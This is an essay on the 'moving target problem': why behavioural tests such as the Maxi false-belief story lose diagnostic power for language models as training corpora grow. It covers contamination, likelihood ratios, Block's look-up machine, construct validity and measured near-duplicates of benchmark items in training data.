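# The moving target problem: why behavioural tests for cognitive mechanisms lose diagnostic power as training data scales

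## Behavioural tests, mechanisms and growing training data

A false-belief test is a short story followed by a question about what one of its characters believes. Developmental psychologists have used such tests since the 1980s to find out at what age children understand that another person can be mistaken. *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001) retells the classic version, which comes from a 1983 study by Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner. A boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in the kitchen cupboard and leaves to play. While he is out, his mother moves the chocolate to a drawer. Maxi comes back, and the experimenter asks where he will look for it.

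Four- and five-year-olds often answer that Maxi will look in the cupboard. Psychologists read this as evidence that the child knows Maxi will act on what he believes, since he believes the chocolate is in the cupboard when it is actually in the drawer. Many three-year-olds choose the drawer. The youngest preschoolers name the chocolate's real location so regularly that as a group they score below chance, which shows that they are not guessing.

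Suppose a large language model, a program trained on a huge collection of human writing to produce text, also answers "the cupboard". Its training data almost certainly includes the Maxi story, textbook explanations of the right answer, and many stories with the same structure but different names and objects. From these, the model may have learned to track what characters believe, or it may have learned a rule of thumb that the answer in a story of this shape is the first hiding place. Either would produce the same words, so a researcher learns less from the model's answer than from the child's.

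The difficulty extends beyond false belief to analogy puzzles, logic problems and other tests that researchers use to look for a particular kind of thinking in machines. It also tends to get worse, because developers have trained successive generations of models on more text while the tests have stayed the same, so "moving target problem" is a fair name for it. The problem is with the tests. Even if the Maxi story no longer separates models that track beliefs from models that do not, a given model may still track them.

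### What a test has to exclude

A behavioural test scores only what a system does, so researchers have to infer from the score whether the system has a cognitive mechanism, meaning an internal process such as keeping track of another person's beliefs. The inference goes wrong when the system has a shortcut, a way of reaching the right answer without using the mechanism. Diagnostic power is how well a result separates systems that have the mechanism from systems that lack it. The Maxi story has a good deal of diagnostic power with preschoolers, because a child who cannot yet track Maxi's belief feels a strong pull towards the wrong answer.

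Experimenters protect the inference with control questions. Besides asking where Maxi will look, they ask where the chocolate really is and where Maxi put it. *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering* (2018), which adapted a related version of the story for machines, explains that these questions are meant to ensure that the child followed the events and did not answer the belief question correctly by luck. Wellman and colleagues excluded from their analysis any condition in which fewer than 60% of the children answered the control questions correctly. Control questions identify children who did not follow the story, but they would not identify a child who had already heard it together with its answer. Experimenters testing three-year-olds had little reason to worry about that possibility.

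The best-known case of a missed alternative explanation is Clever Hans, a horse in early-1900s Germany that appeared to solve sums, read clocks and identify composers, giving his answers by tapping a hoof. Melanie Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay drawn from a lecture at the NeurIPS 2025 machine-learning conference, recounts how observers first suspected the trainer of passing him the answers. But Hans could still perform with the trainer away, and an official study in 1904 concluded that his abilities were genuine. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then tested Hans with questioners who did not know the answers, and with questioners whose faces were hidden from him. Hans failed under both conditions. He had been using slight changes in the questioner's expression to tell when to stop tapping. Questioners made these changes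 unintentionally, and Pfungst could not suppress his own even when he tried.

Sending the trainer away was a real control because it ruled out fraud by the trainer, but it left open the possibility that any questioner would give the answer away.

In *Machine Psychology*, a review of psychological experiments on language models, Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) state the general rule that the expected behaviour supports the presence of a mechanism only if the test controls well for other explanations. Failures also need careful interpretation. People who can do arithmetic still make mistakes in easy sums, so psychologists distinguish competence from performance on a particular occasion.

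Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a test measures the ability its users say it measures. Mitchell points out that a test may have reasonable construct validity for people and still mislead when a machine takes it, because its designers relied on assumptions about the test-taker. Someone writing a school exam, for example, can assume that no candidate has absorbed most of what has been published about it. A test's validity therefore depends on who takes it, and a test that is valid for children needs fresh evidence to show that it is valid for language models.

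### How developers train a language model, and on how much text

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer trains the model to predict each token in a text, a word or a piece of a word, from the tokens before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual text more probable. The procedure treats a psychology paper like any other document. If the paper prints the Maxi story and then the correct answer, the model is trained to predict that answer after that story.

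DeepSeek (2026), a Chinese AI company, describes the training stages that followed pretraining for its V4 models. It first trained a separate specialist model for each of several fields, including mathematics, coding and following instructions. Each specialist went through supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good examples from its field, and then reinforcement learning, in which a scoring system rates the model's own answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. DeepSeek then trained a single model to match the specialists' outputs. Much of the material in these later stages consists of problems with answers that a program can check. Many tests have the same form, so a model can practise a type of test long after pretraining has ended.

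Training datasets have grown enormously. All but the last row below come from a table of training datasets kept by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. The last row is DeepSeek's figure for its own model.

| Model | Date | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 0.37 trillion tokens |
| Chinchilla | March 2022 | 1.4 trillion |
| Llama 3 (70B) | April 2024 | 15 trillion |
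| Qwen3 (235B) | April 2025 | 36 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 trillion |

Training data grew about a hundredfold in the five years from GPT-3 to Qwen3, or roughly two and a half times a year. Epoch AI gives a faster general trend for language datasets, 3.7 times a year, in a table that goes back to 2010. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) cites Epoch AI for growth "by a factor of thousands since 2020", but Epoch AI's table does not support that figure. Even the table's largest entry, 150 trillion for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, would give a factor of about four hundred, and that entry looks odd beside the 23 trillion listed for a smaller model that OpenAI released on the same day.

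These figures count each data point once, however often the model sees it in training, according to Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026), which republishes Epoch AI's numbers. A hundredfold increase therefore means a hundred times as much distinct text, with correspondingly more room for retellings of a well-known test.

It is hard to tell whether the growth continues at this pace. DeepSeek's 2026 figure is no higher than Qwen3's from a year earlier, and Epoch AI's table has no entries for Claude or Gemini models. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, reports that it can now scale its training data to on the order of 100 trillion tokens, but that total includes images and other media as well as text. Raw data is not in short supply. Epoch AI estimates that the largest public datasets, before filtering, are about ten times the size of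 the largest datasets now used to train models.

Machine-learning researchers used to train a system on one part of a dataset and test it on a part they had held back. The growth of training data has weakened this safeguard. Hagendorff and colleagues note that the separation is hard to maintain when the training data come from the internet at large. Still, a large corpus does not necessarily contain a given test, since developers filter their data and some try to remove test items.

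### Saturation, contamination and lost diagnostic power

When people call a benchmark (a standard set of test items) "dead" or "broken", they may mean any of three things. The benchmark may be saturated, with leading models scoring so high that it no longer ranks them. Its items may be in the training data, which researchers call contamination. Or passing it may no longer distinguish systems that have the mechanism it tests for from systems that lack it. These conditions often occur together, so they are easy to confuse.

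The Maxi story, given to older children, is an example of saturation alone. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, children all over the world go from consistently wrong to consistently correct on such tasks, typically in the preschool years, so a teacher could not use the story to rank a class of seven-year-olds. But those children have not studied the test, and passing is still evidence of the ability, because a child without it would still be likely to choose the drawer.

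ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, is a case of contamination without saturation. Spiesberger and colleagues searched the training data of Olmo 3, whose developers publish everything they train it on, and found at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test set there word for word. The copies were in the reinforcement learning data, and the Olmo team has since corrected the error. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained the model further on exact copies of half the puzzles, with worked solutions, its accuracy rose by 11.5 percentage points on that half and by 6.5 on the other, so the earlier exposure had evidently not made the answers automatic. Researchers would have to measure how much that exposure weakened a correct answer as evidence of the ability being tested, because finding the puzzles in the corpus doesn't establish this. If a corpus contains a puzzle without its solution, a correct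 answer may be nearly as strong evidence as if the model had never seen the puzzle.

A pass can also be misleading even if the model has never seen the test items and gets many of them wrong. *Line Goes Up?* (Fodor, 2025), a critique of benchmarks, describes an analysis of BERT, an early language model, on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. BERT models relied mostly on surface cues, such as whether the word "all" or "some" appeared in the premises, and their performance broke down on items where those cues didn't help. Someone looking only at the overall score would have overestimated how much logic the models were using.

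The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Harder items can fix saturation and secret items can prevent contamination, but a benchmark with both may still leave its users unsure what it measures. Fodor makes this complaint about FrontierMath, a set of new problems that mathematicians wrote and kept unpublished. The problems may well require deep insight from a human solver, but the grading doesn't show whether they require it from a language model, because it checks only a numerical answer and not the reasoning. The complaint applies however good the models are at mathematics.

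### A fixed test and a changing test-taker

Any test of this kind depends on an assumption about what the test-taker has already seen. For young children, that assumption is safe and stays safe from one decade to the next. Wellman and colleagues could pool 178 studies, gathered up to January 1998, and estimate how age, country and task details affected the results without having to check whether children in the later studies had more exposure to the Maxi story. Researchers comparing a model from 2020 with one from 2026 need to check whether the later model was trained on more text about the task.

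Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis contrasted children with GPT-3 in *How Not to Test GPT-3* (2023), a post for *Communications of the ACM* prompted by a report that GPT-3 could pass false-belief tests. Experimenters can be confident that three-year-olds have not read the developmental literature. But GPT-3 had trained on all of Wikipedia, where at least seven English articles discuss the experiments, and scientific articles had cited the two classic papers more than 11,000 times. These numbers give an idea of how widely a successful test spreads. Citations are a loose measure of exposure, though, since few citing papers retell the story, and Marcus and Davis had no access to GPT-3's training data.

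Testing models spreads the test items further. Papers that report a model's results often print some of the items, with the correct answers and an explanation of the model's errors. Blogs and forums repeat the best examples, and the next round of data collection can include all of this material. Marcus and Davis believed that this often happened to their own published examples. Using a test can therefore reduce its diagnostic power, because a paper that explains why models fail an item also shows how to pass it.

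Developers want high scores on well-known benchmarks, and Fodor argues that they deliberately shape their models and training data to achieve them. Similarly, when people practise or are coached on parts of an IQ test, their scores on those parts rise, but the test then predicts their performance on other tasks less well. Psychologists respond by limiting how often one person may take a given test. It is hard to see how anyone could apply such a limit to a model whose training data already contains the test many times over.

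A model that had learned to track beliefs from novels would still have the mechanism. Children also learn about minds from experience, and psychologists have studied whether family conversation and pretend play help them do it. But text about the tests gives a model another way to reach the same answers, and larger corpora tend to contain more of that text. When a new model passes a false-belief story that an old one failed, we cannot tell from the score alone whether the new model is better at tracking what people believe or just more familiar with the story.

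## Why a correct answer can stop being evidence

How much a pass tells us depends on how often a system without the mechanism would pass too. Call the mechanism M. The likelihood ratio of a pass is

P(pass | M) ÷ P(pass | not M)

where P stands for probability and the bar means "given". If a system that tracks beliefs passes a test 95% of the time, and a system that doesn't track them passes 10% of the time, the ratio is 9.5.

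Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, multiplies the odds you gave M before the test by this ratio. Someone who thought M as likely as not starts at odds of 1 to 1 and moves to 9.5 to 1 after a pass, a probability of about 90%. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

The ratio changes mostly because its denominator, the chance that a system without the mechanism passes, changes. A system with the mechanism will usually pass any reasonable test, so the numerator stays close to 1. *Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026), a paper on how generative AI produces false positives in science, makes this point. Its main example is software that tries to reconstruct, from a brain scan, the picture a person was looking at. Suppose judges ask only whether the reconstruction looks realistic. A genuine reconstruction might pass 95% of the time, and a spurious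 one, which the image generator has mostly made up, might pass 90% of the time, for a ratio of 1.06. If the judges instead have to use the reconstruction to pick the true picture out of a hundred, a genuine one might succeed 90% of the time and a spurious one 1% of the time, for a ratio of 90. Changing the test turns a pass from almost no evidence that the reconstruction is genuine into strong evidence.

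Statisticians who don't assign probabilities to hypotheses have a similar requirement, which the philosopher Deborah Mayo calls severity. Under her definition, given in *Statistical Significance Revisited* (2026), a hypothesis passes a severe test only if it would very probably have failed had it been false. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that isn't severe. Researchers give a language model a personality questionnaire and find that its average scores resemble the human average. Human averages are often near the middle of the 1-to-5 scale. Because some items are worded in reverse, a model with no personality could easily score near the middle too, by ticking the same box every time.

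### A toy model of a growing corpus

A simple model shows how the ratio falls as a training corpus grows. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

Let p be the chance that any one document contains a near-copy of a particular test item along with its answer. The chance that none of N documents contains one is (1 − p)^N, which is very close to e^(−pN) when p is small. The corpus therefore covers the item with probability

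c = 1 − e^(−pN).

Let h be the pass rate of a system that has M, and g the pass rate of a system that lacks M, has never met the item and has to guess. Assume that a system without M does as well as one with M once the corpus covers the item. It then passes at rate h with probability c, and at rate g otherwise:

P(pass | not M) = (1 − c)g + ch = g + (h − g)c.

Kamitani and Shirakawa use an expression of the same form for test data that leaks into a scientific analysis.

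With g at 0.10, h at 0.95 and p at one in a billion, the last two columns give the probability of M for someone who started at 50%.

| Documents in corpus | Coverage | Likelihood ratio of a pass | M after a pass | M after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No coverage | 0% | 9.5 | 90% | 5% |
| 100 million | 10% | 5.3 | 84% | 6% |
| 1 billion | 63% | 1.5 | 60% | 12% |
| 10 billion | over 99.9% | 1.0 | 50% | 50% |

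Corpus size matters only through pN, the expected number of near-copies in the corpus. A pass loses most of its value as evidence by the time pN reaches one. An item a thousand times rarer than the one in the table would still have a ratio of 8.8 at ten billion documents, while a story as popular as Maxi's would have lost its value much earlier. If documents average 1,000 tokens, GPT-3's training data comes to about 370 million documents and Qwen3's, five years later, to 36 billion. Over that period, the ratio for the item in the table would have dropped from 2.6 to 1.0.

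Failures also lose diagnostic value, but at a larger training scale than passes do. With no coverage, a failure is 18 times as likely from a system without M as from a system with it. At a billion documents it is still about seven times as likely, although a pass is by then very weak evidence. At ten billion, both kinds of system fail 5% of the time, so a failure provides no evidence about which kind produced it.

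### A dead test doesn't count against the model

In the bottom row of the table, the probability of M is 50% whether the system passes or fails. Someone who began at 80% would stay at 80%. The result is no longer evidence either way, so it gives no reason to think that the model lacks the mechanism. The claim that the model can't really do the task needs evidence beyond the answer's presence in the training data. A pass could count against M only if systems without M passed more often than systems with it. If rote answers were right 99% of the time and worked-out answers 95% of the time, the ratio at full coverage would be 0.96, so a pass would barely lower the probability of M.

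In *The Mimicry Trap*, Gilestro treats checking whether a particular result depends on overlap with the training data as a routine part of testing, but objects to dismissing every result as contamination without checking or saying what would settle the matter, because then no evidence can count. Gilestro adds that people learn from examples too, and nobody asks a mathematician to prove that she has never seen a similar problem. That is a fair point against blanket dismissal, but results from a leaked test should still be discounted, just as we would discount a student's mark if we found out that she had memorised the exam paper.

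A child and a model can both say "the cupboard" and still warrant different verdicts, because a system's training data changes how likely it is to pass without the mechanism. One might call this a double standard, and Li (2025) makes a similar argument about consciousness in *Perfect AI Mimicry and the Epistemology of Consciousness*. If an artificial system gives us exactly the evidence that a human does, Li argues, consistency requires the same verdict on both, and anyone who refuses has to appeal to hidden properties that we never check in other people. But no observation or interaction could tell Li's imagined system apart from a person, whereas the model here has only given one right answer. Researchers can also look up what a system was trained on when the developer lets them, so it is not hidden in Li's sense.

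Ned Block's 1981 philosophy paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* describes Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. He plays Black against one and White against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves into the other game. Once we know this, his games stop being evidence that he is good at chess, even though the moves are the same. He may still be good at chess, but we would have to watch him play without copying to find out.

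### What the toy model leaves out

Developers filter their data and remove duplicates, which lowers p. How much p falls depends on what the filter detects. A filter that matches wording will miss a retelling with new names and a different hiding place.

Models also don't learn everything in their training data. Olmo 3, for example, had not fully learned the ZebraLogic puzzles in its data. If a system without M learns the answer from a near-copy only half the time, the ratio at full coverage is 1.8 instead of 1.0, so a correct answer is still weak evidence for M.

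The toy model is also too optimistic because it counts only near-copies of an item. A system can learn a rule of thumb from thousands of other items of the same type and apply it to a new story. Keeping the item secret doesn't prevent this, and neither does making the test longer. Suppose a system in the billion-document row passes ten items. If the corpus covers each item independently, the ten passes have a combined ratio of about 54. If the items share one shortcut, so that the corpus covers either all ten or none, the combined ratio is 1.6, barely above the 1.5 from a single pass. Kamitani and Shirakawa make the same point about galleries of impressive AI outputs, where successes that share a shortcut or a leak provide much less evidence than the same number of independent successes would.

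Finally, the model treats M as equally likely at every corpus size. But a larger corpus contains more novels and other writing from which a system may learn to track beliefs, so M may become more likely while the test for it stops working. A system trained on ten billion documents could well be more likely to have M than one trained on a hundred million, but the fact that it passed the old test would not be the reason to think so.

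### Block's look-up machine

Block used the chess example to defend a stranger thought experiment. It starts with every conversation that two people could type in an hour, which is an enormous but finite number. A team of programmers picks out all the conversations in which one party's replies make sense, perhaps by working out what Block's Aunt Bertha would say, and records them on tape. When a judge types a sentence, a machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, chooses one at random and types out the next line. When the judge replies, the machine searches for conversations that begin with those three lines, and so on.

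The machine gives a sensible answer to anything the judge might say, yet Block argues that it has "the intelligence of a toaster" and that all the intelligence it shows belongs to its programmers. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. In the toy model, every possible item is covered, so no typed test of an hour or less, however clever or new, could distinguish this machine from a system that thinks.

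*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, disputes his conclusion, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour matters rather than its inner process. The more common objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block estimates that there are around 10^1500 possible hour-long conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that the machine need only be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what the word "intelligence" means.

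That answer is good enough for a dispute about meaning, but the size of the table matters a great deal to someone testing a real model. No real system can store a reply to everything, so Gilestro infers that any machine we could build that passed a sufficiently demanding conversation test would have to be doing something more interesting than look-up. This inference holds only for wide-ranging tests, though. A model could easily store a published set of a few hundred false-belief stories.

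### Whether pattern matching rules out the mechanism

The discussion so far has covered only systems that either have the mechanism or rely on a shortcut. Trained models may do something in between, and philosophers disagree about whether having the mechanism rules out relying on a shortcut.

The sceptic's starting point, as Millière and Buckner (2024) describe it in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, is that neural networks can memorise the labels of millions of examples even when experimenters have assigned them at random, leaving no principle to learn. A high score on familiar material therefore doesn't require abstraction, and a language model could in principle be a real version of Block's machine. Millière and Buckner don't believe that it is one, but they recommend treating this as the null hypothesis, the explanation that evidence has to rule out.

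*Representation in large language models* (2025) describes an experiment that rules out a lookup table for one small model. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no entry for 13 × 12, so the test is whether a model can handle inputs it has never seen. Researchers trained a model called Othello-GPT on move sequences from the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. It continued new games with legal moves 99.99% of the time. They then retrained it on data that left out a quarter of the game tree, the branching set of all possible games, and tested it on games from the whole tree. It still made legal moves 99.98% of the time, even though a table of stored games would have had no entry for many of those positions.

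A sceptic who gives up the claim that a system looks up exact answers can still claim that it does approximate retrieval, grouping inputs by shared features and giving similar inputs similar outputs. *Representation in large language models* illustrates this with a translator that has learned to turn "kitten" into the French *chaton*. Most of the letter pairs in the new word "kitty" also occur in "kitten", so the translator answers *chaton* again, which is correct but uses no information about cats. The paper argues that these groups are themselves learned representations, so approximate retrieval is a way of having representations rather than an alternative to them. This is correct, but it leaves open what the groups represent. The translator represents letter pairs. Similarly, a model that groups together stories in which an object moves while someone is away, and answers with the first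 hiding place, represents a type of story rather than a belief.

The strongest counterargument is that fitting enough examples can produce the mechanism. Gilestro compares the size of a typical model, Llama 3.1 70B, with the size of its training text. The model takes up about 140 gigabytes and the text at least 4 to 15 terabytes. The model can't have stored all of that text, so it must have found regularities in it, and sometimes the most compact way to reproduce a set of answers is to use the procedure that generates them. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes a network that learned such a procedure for modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. The network first memorised its training examples, then developed a general algorithm, and finally shed the memorised part.

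Millière and Buckner place this in a long tradition. Empiricist philosophers such as David Hume thought that intelligence could consist of copying abstract patterns from experience in a flexible enough way. On this view, rote recall and understanding are two ends of a scale, and a rule gets closer to the mechanism as it handles more kinds of case. In the second part of their survey, they conclude, with some qualifications, that language models are more than approximate look-up tables.

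But compression doesn't always lead to the mechanism. As Gilestro points out, a program like gzip shrinks files without understanding them, and language models do memorise benchmark items. Addition is a favourable case because the examples vary so much that the general rule is the simplest thing that fits them all. Printed false-belief stories vary far less. If nearly all of them end with the character looking in the first hiding place, then "name the first hiding place" fits them as well as tracking beliefs does, and it is simpler. Training on more copies of the standard story wouldn't favour belief tracking over that rule, but training on stories with many different outcomes might.

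If the difference is one of degree, then "not M" covers everything from a memorised sentence to a rule that works nearly everywhere, and P(pass | not M) has no single value. A tester has to specify which rival rule she wants to exclude and choose an item on which that rule and M would give different answers. If Maxi watches through the window while his mother moves the chocolate, belief tracking predicts that he will look in the drawer, but the rule of thumb still predicts the cupboard. Both predict the cupboard in the original story, so treating the difference as one of degree doesn't restore that story's diagnostic power.

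The sceptic's claim also has to be testable. Gilestro argues that calling a performance mimicry means saying that some property is missing, and that a critic who can't say what observable difference the property would make is no longer making an empirical claim.

### What it takes for a test to measure a mechanism

When we use the likelihood ratio, we assume that we know what M is and could tell, at least in principle, which systems have it. Psychologists have argued about this kind of assumption since the 1950s under the name of construct validity. A construct is an attribute, such as anxiety or reasoning ability, that a test is supposed to reflect but nobody can observe directly.

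Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, hold that a construct gets its meaning from a network of predictions linking it to other constructs and to observations. They imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when told they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition, and further results help to decide which. The scores also correlate with how tense a student's friends say he is, and with how badly his thinking suffers after a painful electric shock. They hardly correlate with social class or career aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation. None of these results alone proves that the test measures anxiety, but together they leave few other plausible explanations.

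Cronbach and Meehl also discuss coaching, and their reasoning applies directly to contaminated benchmarks. When coaching raises a pupil's test score, the test is still a valid measure of intellectual functioning if her intellectual work at school also improves, but a poor one if it doesn't.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, think that this confuses what validity is with how we find out about it. For them, a test is valid if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. By this standard, a false-belief test is invalid for a group of language models if their scores differ only because some have seen more copies of the story, however well those scores correlate with other things.

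On a third account, which Samuel Messick proposed and Michael Kane developed, validity depends on whether evidence supports the conclusions people draw from a score. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares all three accounts as foundations for testing language models and chooses the one by Cronbach and Meehl, who called the web of predictions a "nomological network". Freiesleben argues that the causal account is too demanding, because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an inner attribute, and researchers who examine the insides of models have mostly found mechanisms for narrow things such as addition or the location of Paris. In Freiesleben's view, Messick and Kane's account requires too little, because it deals mostly with how people use scores and not much with what the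 construct is.

Freiesleben would start with an established theory of human abilities and test whether models show the relations it predicts. One such theory expects reasoning to go with working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it, and to have little to do with emotional intelligence. If a model scores very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, as some studies suggest, either the tests or the theory is wrong. Freiesleben would usually suspect the tests first. Borsboom and colleagues had objected that correlations are never enough. Freiesleben answers that a causal structure, if it exists, will produce correlations, so a test that fails to show them is suspect on either view. Language models suit this method because researchers can give one model any number of tests, which they can't do with people.

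The two accounts answer somewhat different questions. Freiesleben asks when we may describe a model in words like "reasoning", and a good fit with the network may justify that. The claim that a model has a particular mechanism is causal, so Borsboom and colleagues better explain what must be true for it to hold. The network is then a way to collect evidence for that claim.

Sühr and colleagues point out that comparing groups' scores on a human test requires measurement invariance, which means that test-takers with the same level of the trait are equally likely to give each answer, whichever group they belong to. Coverage breaks this condition because it raises the pass rate of language models that lack the trait without changing children's pass rate.

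Freiesleben recognises that contamination can spoil an individual test, but it can also spoil the network. If the corpus covers both the reasoning tests and the working-memory tests, models that have absorbed more of it will do better on both, and the scores will correlate as the theory predicts even if no model has either ability. Like any other result, a correlation is weaker evidence for a mechanism the more likely it would be without that mechanism. The useful predictions are of results that exposure alone would probably not produce, such as a correlation close to zero between two tests that the corpus covers equally well.

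## Near-copies of tests in training data and their effect on scores

The toy model of a growing corpus used invented numbers. In it, one document in a billion contains a near-copy of a test item, and a near-copy lets a system without the mechanism pass as often as a system with it. Researchers can measure how common near-copies are by searching a published training corpus, and how far they raise scores by training a model on them.

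### What word-matching filters miss

Developers usually look for test items in their training data by matching strings of text. OpenAI treated a run of 13 words shared with a test item as contamination for GPT-3, and a shared run of 50 characters for GPT-4. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, showed how easily a reworded item gets past such a filter. They had a language model rephrase each test item, ran the filter on the result, and tried again if the filter caught it. In one item from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day, and she eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each. In the rephrased version, the ducks "produce" the eggs and Janet has hers for her "morning meal". The arithmetic is identical, but a search for ten shared words in a row finds no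 match.

Yang and colleagues then trained models on the rephrased test sets. Llama 2 13B, a fairly small model, rose from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM8K. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, it rose from 54.8% to 85.9%, or to 80.9% when the training questions were in Chinese. A programming model of the same size rose from 36.0% to 81.1% on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems on which GPT-4 scored 67.0%. These conditions were extreme, since the models trained on a version of every test item, 16 times over for MMLU. The results show that rewording a test item does little to stop a model from learning its answer, but they don't show how much reworded items raise scores in ordinary training.

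Yang and colleagues looked for reworded test items by retrieving the training texts closest in meaning to each item and asking GPT-4 whether any of them was the same problem. They found matches for 8–18% of HumanEval's problems in two widely used pretraining datasets. They found matches for 12.8% in a dataset that GPT-3.5 had written, so developers who train on text from other models can include reworded test items unintentionally.

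Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, scored each test problem by its closest match in the training data of existing models, removed the problems with close matches, and recalculated accuracy on the rest. On MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, the largest StarCoderBase model fell from 41.6% to 33.8% when they removed only perfect matches, and to 29.7% when they removed every problem scoring above 80 out of 100. The model's developers had already used a string-matching filter to remove MBPP problems from that data. Contamination may not explain the whole fall, because exercises that many people have written up are probably easier than average, and removing them would lower the score even of a model that had never seen them.

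### Searching Olmo 3's training data

Spiesberger and colleagues ran a larger search on Olmo 3 for exact and semantic duplicates of test items. An exact duplicate contains a test item word for word, apart from formatting. A semantic duplicate is a training example that is worded differently, but learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. Semantic duplicates include paraphrases as well as harder problems that contain the test problem as a special case.

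The researchers took a 1% random sample of the pretraining data and all of the data from later training stages, about 260 gigabytes of text. An embedding model converted each passage into a list of numbers, with similar lists for passages with similar meanings. For every item in MBPP and in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, the researchers took the 100 closest passages in each of five datasets. They used Gemini 3 Flash, a language model, to flag semantic duplicates among these passages, and the stronger Gemini 3 Pro to check the flagged ones. They found at least one semantic duplicate for every MBPP item and for 75.9% of CodeForces items.

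One MBPP exercise is to write a function that takes a string of 0s and 1s and finds the stretch in which the 0s outnumber the 1s by the most. The matching training example gives a worked solution for finding the largest sum of any unbroken stretch of a list of numbers, with no mention of strings or counting. Counting each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1 turns the first problem into the second. Spiesberger and colleagues found that the two problems looked different but shared an algorithm in 63% of the CodeForces pairs and 43% of the MBPP pairs they classified. The problems were nearly word-for-word copies in only 15% of the CodeForces pairs and 2% of the MBPP pairs.

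Whether such a pair should count as contamination depends on what the test is for. A student who sees that the binary-string exercise is really a sum problem has done some of the thinking that a programming test is meant to detect. MBPP also consists of common exercises, such as finding the volume of a sphere or picking the even numbers out of a list, which any large collection of code will include. The 100% figure therefore shows that MBPP cannot test whether a model can write programs unlike those it has seen, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the model has reproduced memorised answers.

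The judge's errors also affect these figures. On pairs that the researchers had labelled by hand, Gemini 3 Flash wrongly called about 5% of the unrelated MBPP pairs duplicates. At that rate, a hundred unrelated passages would produce about five false duplicates, so almost any test item would seem to have one. The second check should have removed many of these, and 90% of MBPP items already had a duplicate when the researchers counted only the closest matches, which leaves much less room for error. The true share is therefore probably high. The CodeForces figure is more likely too low, because the judge never mistook an unrelated CodeForces pair for a duplicate but missed 30% of the pairs in which the training problem was the more general one.

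Training data can contain a test problem with a wrong solution. In one CodeForces problem, Alice and Bob take turns eating cakes, and Alice tries to eat as many as possible while Bob tries to stop her. Olmo 3's training data contains a close rewording of this problem with a worked solution, but the program in that solution is wrong because it chooses Bob's moves to help Alice.

### Why the filters did not remove them

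Spiesberger and colleagues ran several developers' published filters on the duplicate pairs they had found. The most effective, GPT-4's 50-character match, removed 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.3% of the MBPP pairs. The procedure Anthropic described for Claude Opus 4.5 removed 0.8% and 0.04%, respectively, and all the methods together removed 10.9% and 0.6%. The filters would remove a larger share of duplicates from raw data, because Olmo's developers had already filtered the easy cases out of this corpus. But the rates show that more filters of the same type would remove few of the remaining duplicates.

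Of the nine model releases whose filters Spiesberger and colleagues listed, only Gemini 2.5's mentioned filtering by meaning, and it gave no details. Some developers of smaller datasets now do more. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes checking 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, using exact matching, a search for near-duplicates and a judgement of meaning. Such a check is practical for a couple of thousand tasks but much harder for trillions of tokens of pretraining text.

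Even exact copies don't always explain much of a score. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data included 70% or more of the larger puzzles in the ZebraLogic test set. The model scored 18% on ZebraLogic after supervised fine-tuning, 28.4% after a stage in which it learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and 32.9% after reinforcement learning. Spiesberger and colleagues found no ZebraLogic puzzles in the data for the middle stage, so they credit the ten-point rise there to better reasoning in general. Even if the copies caused all of the later rise, they added only 4.5 points.

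### No comparable search for psychology items

Nobody appears to have published a similar search for false-belief stories or other psychology test items, and the evidence about them is indirect. *Towards A Holistic Landscape of Situated Theory of Mind* (2023) raises the same concern as Marcus and Davis, that models may have trained on research papers about the tests. Hagendorff and colleagues add that many researchers give models the published items without changing the wording or even the task order.

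Researchers can also check whether a model seems to remember a test item. *ToMBench* (2024), a set of tests of theory of mind (the ability to work out what others think and want), reports such a check on the Sally-Anne test. In this test, which is similar to the Maxi story, Anne moves Sally's marble from a basket to a box while Sally is away. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced versions that closely matched the original when prompted with the scenario.

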